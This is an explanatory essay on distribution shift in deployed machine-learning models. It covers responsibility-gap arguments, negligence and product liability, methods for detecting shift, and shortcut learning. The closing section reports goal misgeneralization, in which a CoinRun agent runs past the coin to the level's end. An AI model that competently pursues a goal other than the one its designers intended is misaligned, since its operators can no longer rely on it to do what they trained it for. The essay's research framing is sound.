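# Distribution shift and the foreseeability of failures in deployed AI models

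## Distribution shift and the argument that nobody could have foreseen the failure

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. A pedestrian detector trained on daytime images may miss people at night, and a diagnostic model trained on one hospital's patients may misdiagnose patients at another. When such a failure hurts somebody, the developer often argues that the situation was new and that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. A court or an investigator then has to decide whether that is true and how much it matters.

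Practitioners expect distribution shift. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, calls shifts in the data "one of the most common problems" of putting models into production, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring uncertainty in neural networks, also treats them as common. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* examined models that predict hospital deaths, using more than 109,000 cases from a German university hospital. Yet it says of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic that "it was not foreseeable to what extent the data distribution would change". Both statements can be true, because a person can expect the data to shift without being able to foresee how much.

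### Why a good test score covers only familiar inputs

To build a model, developers collect examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (a photograph, say) with the correct answer $y$ ("pedestrian"). The model is a formula $f$ with many adjustable numbers. A loss function $l$ measures how bad the answer $f(x)$ is when the truth is $y$, and training consists of changing the numbers, over and over, to lower the average loss on the $n$ examples:

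$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A pedestrian detector is trained on examples rather than given a written rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Training keeps whatever lowers the average error on those examples, including shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general.

The developer cares about a different average, the expected loss over all the inputs the model will receive after release. The average over the examples can be used to estimate it if the examples and the later inputs come from the same source. Statisticians describe that source as a probability distribution $P(x, y)$, which gives the chance of each combination of input $x$ and correct answer $y$. The training distribution is the one the training examples come from, or the one the developers assume they come from.

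Before release, developers estimate a model's error rate by running it on a test set of examples they kept out of training. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that with about 10,000 test examples, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate. A stricter calculation that doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation gives about 15,000. Both figures assume that the test examples are a random sample of the population in question. Testing on a hundred million daytime photographs would measure the daytime error rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point but leave the night-time rate unknown.

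The closed-world assumption is engineers' term for the belief that the data in training, testing and later use all come from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make this assumption. Most of the ways they list for it to fail are ordinary, such as a camera mounting working loose, fog being thicker than anyone planned for, or a car designed for American roads being imported into Britain.

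### How the world can differ from the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between training and use in $P(x, y)$, the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. Different parts of this distribution can change.

In covariate shift, some inputs (or "covariates", in statistics) become more common and others rarer, so $P(x)$ changes. The probability of each answer given the input, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model was not trained on drawings.

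In label shift, the proportions of the correct answers, $P(y)$, change, but the inputs that go with each answer, $P(x|y)$, stay the same. Influenza produces the same cough in July and in January, but a much larger share of the people who cough in January have it, so a model trained on summer patients will tend to underestimate the probability of influenza in winter patients.

In concept shift, $P(y|x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. In the United States, for example, "coke" means one brand in some places and any fizzy drink in others, so a system that takes orders could interpret the word correctly in one state and incorrectly in another.

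A hypothetical example shows how covariate shift can make an accurate test score misleading. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 30 percent by night, and 2 percent of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. A taxi company then buys the system, and half the pedestrians its cars encounter are out at night. The miss rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%, nearly ten times as high, though the model has not changed. Anyone with the two separate rates and the company's timetable could have calculated this before the first ride.

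The general version of this calculation weights each example by the ratio $P_{use}(x)/P_{train}(x)$, which is how much more often similar examples occur in use than in training. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the method fails where the denominator is zero. If the developers' data had held no night scenes, the 30 percent would be missing and no reweighting could supply it. An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce, and the ordinary test score gives almost no information about how a model performs on such inputs.

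No method can guarantee good performance without some assumption about how the training and deployment distributions relate. The textbook illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog becomes a cat, but the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Theorists therefore look for conditional guarantees. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), for instance, aims to bound a model's error on new data by its error on familiar data plus a measure of how far the distribution has moved. Large general-purpose models still have this problem, despite their broad training data. People often adapt these models to a new task by putting worked examples in the prompt. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence from models that handle images as well as text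 that this adaptation is vulnerable to shifts between the worked examples and the real cases.

Some of the clearest cases come from hospitals. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found shifts when COVID-19 arrived, between types of hospital, and after the number of certain blood tests run at one hospital changed. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart-damage test, which seems at least as likely to cause trouble, but this produced no shift. The cause of a failure can also remain uncertain afterward. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the changed mix of patients as a possible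 explanation, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short.

### Matthias's argument

The philosophical case for the developer's answer is older than most of the systems that now give occasion for it. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), had in mind chiefly machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. One of his examples is an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. Another is a robot dog that finds out that galloping saves battery power and collides with a small child. The manufacturer wrote neither behavior into the machine. In outline the argument runs:

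1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which takes knowledge of the relevant facts and the ability to predict what will happen.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict how it will behave.
3. So the makers and operators lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. No other person has that control either, so nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

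The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which, on this argument, it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap. He means this for both law and morals, which he deliberately treats together.

He supports the second premise with an engineering argument. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers can only probe it with test inputs. If the network keeps learning after release, those test results go out of date, and its behavior depends increasingly on its surroundings, over which the maker has little control.

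Part of this also applies to the many models whose weights developers freeze at release. Engineers can test a frozen model on any input they think of, but they cannot list in advance the inputs it will receive in use. Because the model itself does not change, the unpredictability comes largely from those inputs, which is why distribution shift matters so much to the argument.

### What "predict" means

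The first two premises both use the word "predict", and the argument is valid only if the word means the same thing in each. It could mean at least three things. Class foresight is knowing that a class of failure will occur, for example, that this detector will sometimes miss pedestrians in the dark. Rate foresight is knowing roughly how often such failures will occur, say 30 times in 100. Instance foresight is knowing which particular failure will occur, for example, that the detector will miss this woman at this crossing on Thursday evening.

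Fire insurers' business depends on predicting how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. Suppose a company covers 100,000 similar houses, of which about 3 in 1,000 burn each year. It expects 300 fires. If the fires are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.003 × 0.997), or about 17, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the count will fall between 265 and 335. The company can use this estimate to set its premiums, and it can require smoke alarms and refuse to insure a house with bad wiring. If it kept no reserves and went bankrupt after an ordinary year, nobody would accept the excuse that it could not have known which houses would burn.

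Matthias's second premise is true of instance foresight but false of class foresight. He himself writes that errors are "unavoidable features" of systems that learn by trial and error, and a maker who accepts this knows that errors will occur. Whether the maker also has rate foresight depends on the testing. The argument therefore succeeds only if responsibility requires instance foresight.

Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote. He allows that one can predict such machines statistically (in his illustration, 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance), but replies that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. Hardly any human activity could meet a standard that requires a guarantee. A driver who speeds past a school can be responsible for hitting a child without knowing beforehand which child, if any, will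 step into the road. Matthias's own first premise is also less demanding, since it requires only that the agent know "the particular facts surrounding his action". The manufacturer's action is selling the elevator, and a known rate of bad behavior is one of the facts surrounding the sale. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly advertise their dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is close to the main point for anyone judging a harm after the event.

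The argument is partly right, because distribution shift particularly impairs rate foresight. The insurer's figure of 300 holds for a year like the others. After a long drought, the company still knows that houses will burn, but it can no longer use its old tables to predict how many. A developer whose model moves to a new city is in a similar position. So were the German hospital researchers, who remarked on the extent of the change, not on whether an epidemic could cause one. Someone who knows the class of failure but can no longer estimate its rate faces a harder decision than Matthias's argument suggests. They can run new tests, restrict the model's use, watch it closely or wait, and the lack of a reliable number may be a reason to do one of these things.

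### How philosophers have replied

A driver with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. The driver has no control during the crash and could not have predicted whether or when the seizure would come. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that the driver is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. It applies the same reasoning to the owner of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. They cannot know where or when an accident will happen, but "the kinds of accidents that can happen are not unlimited", and a user who is unaware of them ought to have found out. The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap in responsibility when the consequences really are unforeseeable.

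The comparison is a good one, but it shows less than it seems to. Motorists know that people occasionally faint at the wheel, yet few would blame a healthy driver who did. The driver with epilepsy differs because the risk is larger. Blame therefore depends on having some idea of how often a failure happens, as well as foreseeing its class. The comparison also fits the car's maker better than its owner, because the maker is far better placed to know how often the system fails.

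Other philosophers accept that the gap exists but deny that it is troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a version of this position from Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think society can live with such failures if the technology lowers both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if makers push the failure rate as low as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, which is whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers have for bridges. They also distrust a threshold defined by experts alone, and point to medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying exclusively on the profession's opinion of its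 own members.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish several kinds of responsibility. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing. Accountability is a duty to explain one's reasons and actions, which private persons owe one another and officials owe the public. Active responsibility is the duty of engineers, managers and users to prevent future harm. A hospital might owe a patient an explanation for a model's error even if nobody is to blame. Legal liability can be separate from all of these, since a compensation scheme can pay victims without finding anyone at fault, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such a scheme may draw attention away from prevention. They also doubt that learning machines created the difficulty of finding someone to blame, because large organizations have long spread decisions over so many people that no one of them is clearly culpable. And they would hold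 a manager culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behavior.

### What negligence and product liability require

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, an injured person who sues for negligence has to prove four things besides the injury. The first is that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care. A company that puts heavy machines on public roads ordinarily owes this duty to the people around them. The second is breach, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken with the knowledge the defendant had or should have had at the time. Courts often decide this by weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of a precaution.

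The breach must also be a factual cause of the injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. If the developer skipped night-time testing, but the testing would have changed neither the detector nor the decision to release it, the claim fails at this step. Finally, the injury must fall within the scope of liability, which many courts still call proximate cause. This means it must result from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. Usually, the general type of injury must have been foreseeable, but not its extent or the exact way it happened.

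Foresight can matter to duty, breach and scope, but the claimant does not have to show at any of these steps that the defendant could have foreseen the particular accident. Breach does require some notion of likelihood, however. Every carmaker knows that its cars will kill people, and that knowledge alone does not make selling them negligent.

Product liability starts from the product rather than the maker's conduct. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because it differs from its own design, because the design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. If one brake cable in a million leaves the factory with a flaw, the maker is generally liable for the resulting crash, however careful it was. Legal systems differ on whether software alone counts as a product, but a car or an elevator does.

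A model that misses pedestrians at night is usually working as its makers built it, so the dispute will be about design or warnings, where foreseeability matters. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and most European Union countries let a producer argue in its defence that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. If an elevator manufacturer knew that its adaptive software sometimes strands passengers and left this out of the manual, a claim over the missing warning would not depend on whether anyone could have predicted which passenger would be stranded, or on which floor.

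## Establishing whether the input differed from the training data

Before anyone argues about whether a failure was foreseeable, investigators can check the developer's claim that the situation was new. To do this, they need to recover the version of the model that failed, obtain or reconstruct its training data, choose which features to compare, test for a difference, and work out whether any difference caused the failure.

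### Fixing the model and the comparison

Developers update models often, so the version in use when investigators arrive may not be the one that failed. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for comparing a model with its replacement, notes that the new model's performance on the original data "can change unpredictably" even when every input keeps the same correct answer. Investigators therefore need the exact weights of the model that failed, the software that prepared its inputs, and the settings that turned its output into an action, such as the confidence level at which a car brakes.

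Any two photographs differ in some respect, so investigators have to say which differences matter. For a pedestrian detector, they might choose brightness, distance, weather and clothing, and they should choose before looking at the results. Suppose an expert compares the accident image with the training images on 20 unrelated features, and calls a feature unusual if the image falls in the most extreme 5 percent of the training images for that feature. Even an ordinary training image would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of looking unusual in at least one way.

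The comparison should also use features that affect the model's output. In a simulation in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), three standard tests flagged a variable that had shifted slightly, even though the model did not use it and it did not affect the correct answer.

### Testing for a difference

A two-sample test compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones. For a single measurement such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of each batch darker than each possible level and takes the largest gap between the two shares. It then gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution.

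Images contain too many numbers for a statistical test to work well on them directly, so researchers first reduce each image to a few numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of doing this on small images that they had altered, for instance by adding noise or rotating them. The best method tested the outputs of the image classifier, an idea from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). It detected 19 percent of the shifts from 10 new images, 47 percent from 100 and 79 percent from 10,000. After an accident, there is usually only one image to test. The method can show that a city's night-time images differ as a group from the training images, but not whether any particular image is out of distribution. It also misses changes that leave the reduced numbers the same.

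A domain classifier is a second model that learns to tell old data from new. Investigators take equal numbers of old and new examples, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If it is right clearly more than 50 percent of the time, the two sets differ. Investigators can then look at the examples it most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to be interchangeable. Many of the most distinctive examples were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The classifier needs a lot of data. With 100 new images, it detected only 21 percent of the altered sets. It can also succeed by using an irrelevant difference, such as a new camera's color balance.

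Engineers can check whether a single input differs from the training data by measuring its distance from that data in the model's internal features. These features are the list of numbers into which a neural network converts each input before producing an answer. Engineers find the center and spread of these numbers for each class of training example, then measure how far the new input lies from the nearest center. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that such methods easily detect inputs very unlike the training data but do worse on those that resemble it.

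*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why an input's measured distance from the training data can mislead. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with a score of only 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A short distance is therefore weak evidence that an input was familiar. A long distance can also mislead, because irrelevant features affect it. Keeping only the relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar inputs to choose them. After an accident, investigators have such an example, but they may be tempted to choose features that fit their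 theory.

All these methods can compare only recorded data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) make this point about language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, arguing that standard corrections address only the observable part of a shift.

### Rare, absent, relabeled and faulty inputs

Engineers use "out of distribution" for at least four situations, and how well a developer can foresee the failure depends on which one applies. Hodge and colleagues illustrate some of them with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe.

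A rare sign may appear in only a few training images, but the developer could have counted them and collected more to measure the error rate. Chinese signs do not appear in the training data. The developer can still know, without measuring the error rate, that the detector will probably misread them, and can tell customers not to use the car in China.

In concept shift, the correct answer for a familiar input changes. Suppose a country lowers the speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 kilometers per hour. The sign at the town boundary looks the same, so comparing images will not reveal the problem, but anyone who reads the traffic laws will know about it. A sensor fault changes the measurement but not the world being measured. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius for a system that assumes Fahrenheit. Engineers were testing for such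 mistakes long before machine learning, so it would be odd to excuse one as the unpredictable behavior of a learning system.

A model can also fail without any distribution shift. The training data may cover a sign, but the settings that give the best overall score may produce a model that never learns it. If investigators find many similar examples in the training data, the developer's claim that the input was novel is wrong.

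A difference in how data were measured or recorded can look like a change in the world. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two hospitals' monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. A model that predicts sepsis from those readings performs poorly at the second hospital, as if the relation between vital signs and sepsis had changed. Singh and colleagues found a real case in a model that predicts unplanned returns to the hospital. The most important shifted variable was the number of emergency visits, which two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected this, the remaining shift in inputs no longer produced a significant drop in accuracy for any subgroup. Investigators should check how each value was measured and recorded before they conclude that patients,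 roads or customers have changed.

### Whether the difference caused the failure

Many shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), which measured shifts in tumor images between sites, therefore treats a shift as an early warning of "potential performance variation".

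To establish why a model failed, investigators can run the same version on the recorded scene and on copies that differ only in the suspected feature. Editing an image may introduce artifacts, so they should also compare the model's outputs on many real scenes that are similar apart from that feature. If the model gives the right output every time, the fault may lie with the brakes, the operator or the software that acted on the output.

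Error rates help when a single rerun is inconclusive. The hypothetical detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 30 percent by night. If the pedestrians are otherwise alike and darkness never helps, about 29 of every 30 night-time misses would not have happened in daylight. If the night-time rate were only 1.5 percent, this would be true of one miss in three, and the detector would more likely than not have missed the same pedestrian in daylight. That would weaken both the developer's claim that new conditions explain the accident and a claimant's argument that night-time testing would have prevented it.

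### Dividing up a drop in accuracy

A pattern of failures allows a more exact calculation. Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on easy cases and 80 percent accurate on hard ones. At the original site, 80 percent of cases are easy, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%$$

At a new site, only 40 percent are easy. If the model does as well on each kind as before, its accuracy should be

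$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 80\% = 86\%$$

The observed accuracy is 80 percent. Six points of the 12-point drop come from a change in the mix of cases, and the other six come from a change in the relation between the input and the correct answer.

The second figure is a remainder, so it includes anything that the division into easy and hard cases fails to capture. For example, the hard cases may be harder at the new site, or clerks may have recorded wrong answers. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which concerns credit-risk models, has the same limitation because it tests for a changed composition and then for covariate shift, and attributes what is left to deterioration of the model. Chance also affects the remainder. If the 80 percent comes from 400 cases, the margin of error is about four points either way, and the remainder could plausibly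 be anything from two points to ten.

The division can also depend on the mix that an analyst uses for the comparison. Suppose the model is still 95 percent accurate on easy cases at the new site but only 70 percent accurate on hard ones, which again gives 80 percent overall. An analyst can compare the old and new accuracies on either site's mix. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead use a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common at both sites. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input at the old and new sites, its weight is proportional to

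$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

In this example, the shared mix is 64 percent easy and 36 percent hard.

| Mix used for the comparison (easy/hard) | Points from the changed relation | Points from the mix |
|---|---|---|
| New site, 40/60 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared, 64/36 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Old site, 80/20 | 2 | 10 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but two honest experts could give a court quite different figures if they used different mixes. Each expert should therefore state which mix they used and why.

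Real data rarely come sorted into easy and hard cases. Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier and treat the inputs that it cannot confidently assign to either site as shared. Their method requires correct answers for inputs from both sites. It also splits the effect of a change in the mix of cases into the part due to familiar but difficult cases becoming more common and the part due to cases that were rare or absent in training.

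One test of the method used models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained only on people aged 25 or younger, did badly on the general population, mostly because of inputs that were rare in its training data. Training on people of all ages raised its accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. Another training set overrepresented young people. Giving more weight to the older people in it raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent without new data.

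Another model was 70 percent accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the training data. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

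### Which kind of shift dominates

Missing variables like education seem to be common. Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to tables of census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. In 169 pairs of training and target data, accuracy fell by more than eight points. The main cause was a changed relation between inputs and outcomes in 80 percent of these pairs according to their introduction, and in 87.2 percent according to their detailed results. When they moved a taxi model from New York to Bogotá, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, entirely because the relation changed. When they applied a 2010 model of public health insurance to data from 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the changed relation caused only 13 percent of that drop.

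Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised August 2025), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extended the work to eight datasets and again found that changed relations between inputs and outcomes were the most common kind of shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, found the same in 7,650 pairings of American states. They contrast this with images, where changes in the inputs are more common because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. The evidence is narrower than the number of pairs suggests, because much of it comes from the American census and Namkoong is an author of all these studies. Still, investigators can reasonably start by suspecting that a lending model failed because familiar-looking applicants now behave differently, and that a pedestrian detector failed because the scene looked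 different from those in its training data.

More recent methods break averages down by subgroup. Singh and colleagues studied a hospital readmission model whose accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall when it was moved to a second hospital, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8 percent of the patients there. *ShapShift* (2026) divides a change in a model's average prediction among subgroups, but the changed predictions may be correct.

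### Who holds the records

The developer usually has the training data, the old weights and the test results. The hospital, bank or fleet operator may have the inputs, and the correct answers may be elsewhere, in a later diagnosis or a repayment history. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, which would preserve much of this information. It covers the intended environment, the reasons for design decisions and the results of independent tests. While running, the system also logs evidence of any violated safety requirement.

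Investigators can work around some missing evidence. If nobody saved the input, they can restage the scene with the same camera. If the training data are gone but the model is still available, they can measure its error rate under the conditions of the accident, though not how well the training data covered those conditions. If correct answers are scarce, experts can label the examples that a domain classifier identifies as most distinctive. Rabanser and colleagues got a good estimate of accuracy on the new data with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples.

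Other gaps cannot be filled, and they hurt whichever party has to prove the point. A claimant may be unable to show what data a model was trained on. Makers of large language models, for example, seldom disclose it. Courts can often order a party to hand over records, and may hold it against a party that destroyed records it had a duty to keep. But a developer that says its training data contained nothing like the accident also needs records to support that claim, and if it cannot produce them, a court has little reason to believe it.

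## Explaining the failure by shortcuts and misgeneralized goals

An investigator who has shown that darkness or a new hospital caused an error still has to explain why the model was so sensitive to the change. Often the model relied on a shortcut that training rewarded because it lowered the average error.

### Why training rewards shortcuts

Suppose a very simple pedestrian detector uses two features of a scene. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the scene contains a human shape and 0 if not. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if it contains a crosswalk and 0 if not. The detector multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight and adds the results:

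$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

It reports a pedestrian if $s$ is above 0.5. Training adjusts the weights so that $s$ comes close to 1 when there is a pedestrian and close to 0 otherwise.

Now suppose every pedestrian in the training data is on a crosswalk and every crosswalk has a pedestrian on it. The two features are then equal in every example, so the score depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly, including 1 and 0, which use only the human shape, and 0 and 1, which use only the crosswalk. Neither more examples of the same kind nor a test set from the same source would help to choose between these weights.

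In this example, the choice depends on where training starts. Developers usually begin with small random weights. Because the features are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.3 end at 0.8 and 0.2, while weights that start at −0.3 and 0.3 end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both detectors get perfect test scores. When somebody crosses the road away from a crosswalk, the first detector outputs 0.8 and detects the person, while the second outputs 0.2 and misses them.

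The design of a network also affects which features it uses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the answer. The network used location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the answer. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Researchers call a model's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others its inductive bias.

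Sometimes the shortcut contains information that the intended features lack. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that weren't visible in the photograph. If so, the model with the lowest average error has to use the ink. Retraining on the same photographs would tend to reproduce the fault, and a developer who noticed the ink could predict this. When the shortcut adds no information, as in the pedestrian example, whether the model uses it depends much more on inductive bias and chance.

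### X-ray models that could recognize the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

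A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on Mount Sinai and NIH images separately, it scored 0.805 and 0.733. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives 0.861. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from distinguishing the hospitals.

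A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The images therefore contained enough information to identify their source, but the pneumonia model may not have used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues kept the overall pneumonia rate in the training data at 5 percent and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When both systems had a rate of 5 percent, the model scored 0.739 on images from those systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9 percent and NIH 0.1 percent, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

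The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right strongly influenced the network that identified hospitals, but it did not need them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty. In a popular version of this story, the model identified the hospital from the tokens, and Geirhos and colleagues' review mentions them as an example of how it did so. A developer who believed the popular version and blacked out the tokens would probably not have solved the problem.

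Models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays are an even clearer case. Several teams had published models trained on COVID-19 images from one source and images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model. It lost half of its predictive performance when they tested it on X-rays from a Spanish region.

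### Texture, shape and a disputed explanation

The best-known shortcut in image recognition is probably texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the images to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

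The researchers then trained the same network design on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects. The share of shape answers rose to 81 percent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the original training data, in which texture was enough to identify the objects.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the added texture also carried color and fragments of shape, and filled the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy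 when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent when they shuffled small squares of each image, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76 percent after the same shuffling.

These figures favor local shape over texture as the explanation, but the comparison is not quite even because, by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half the texture in place while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. Their method does show that reliance on local shape has declined. ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62 percent of its accuracy after shuffling, and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 percent, though some other designs still depended heavily on local shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that medical models relied more on color and satellite-image models more on texture. An expert therefore should not tell a court that image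 models "see texture" without testing the model in question.

### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Two goals that earn the same reward throughout training are as hard to tell apart as two features that always occur together. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Goal" here describes the agent's behavior and does not imply that it has desires.

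Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this by training an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

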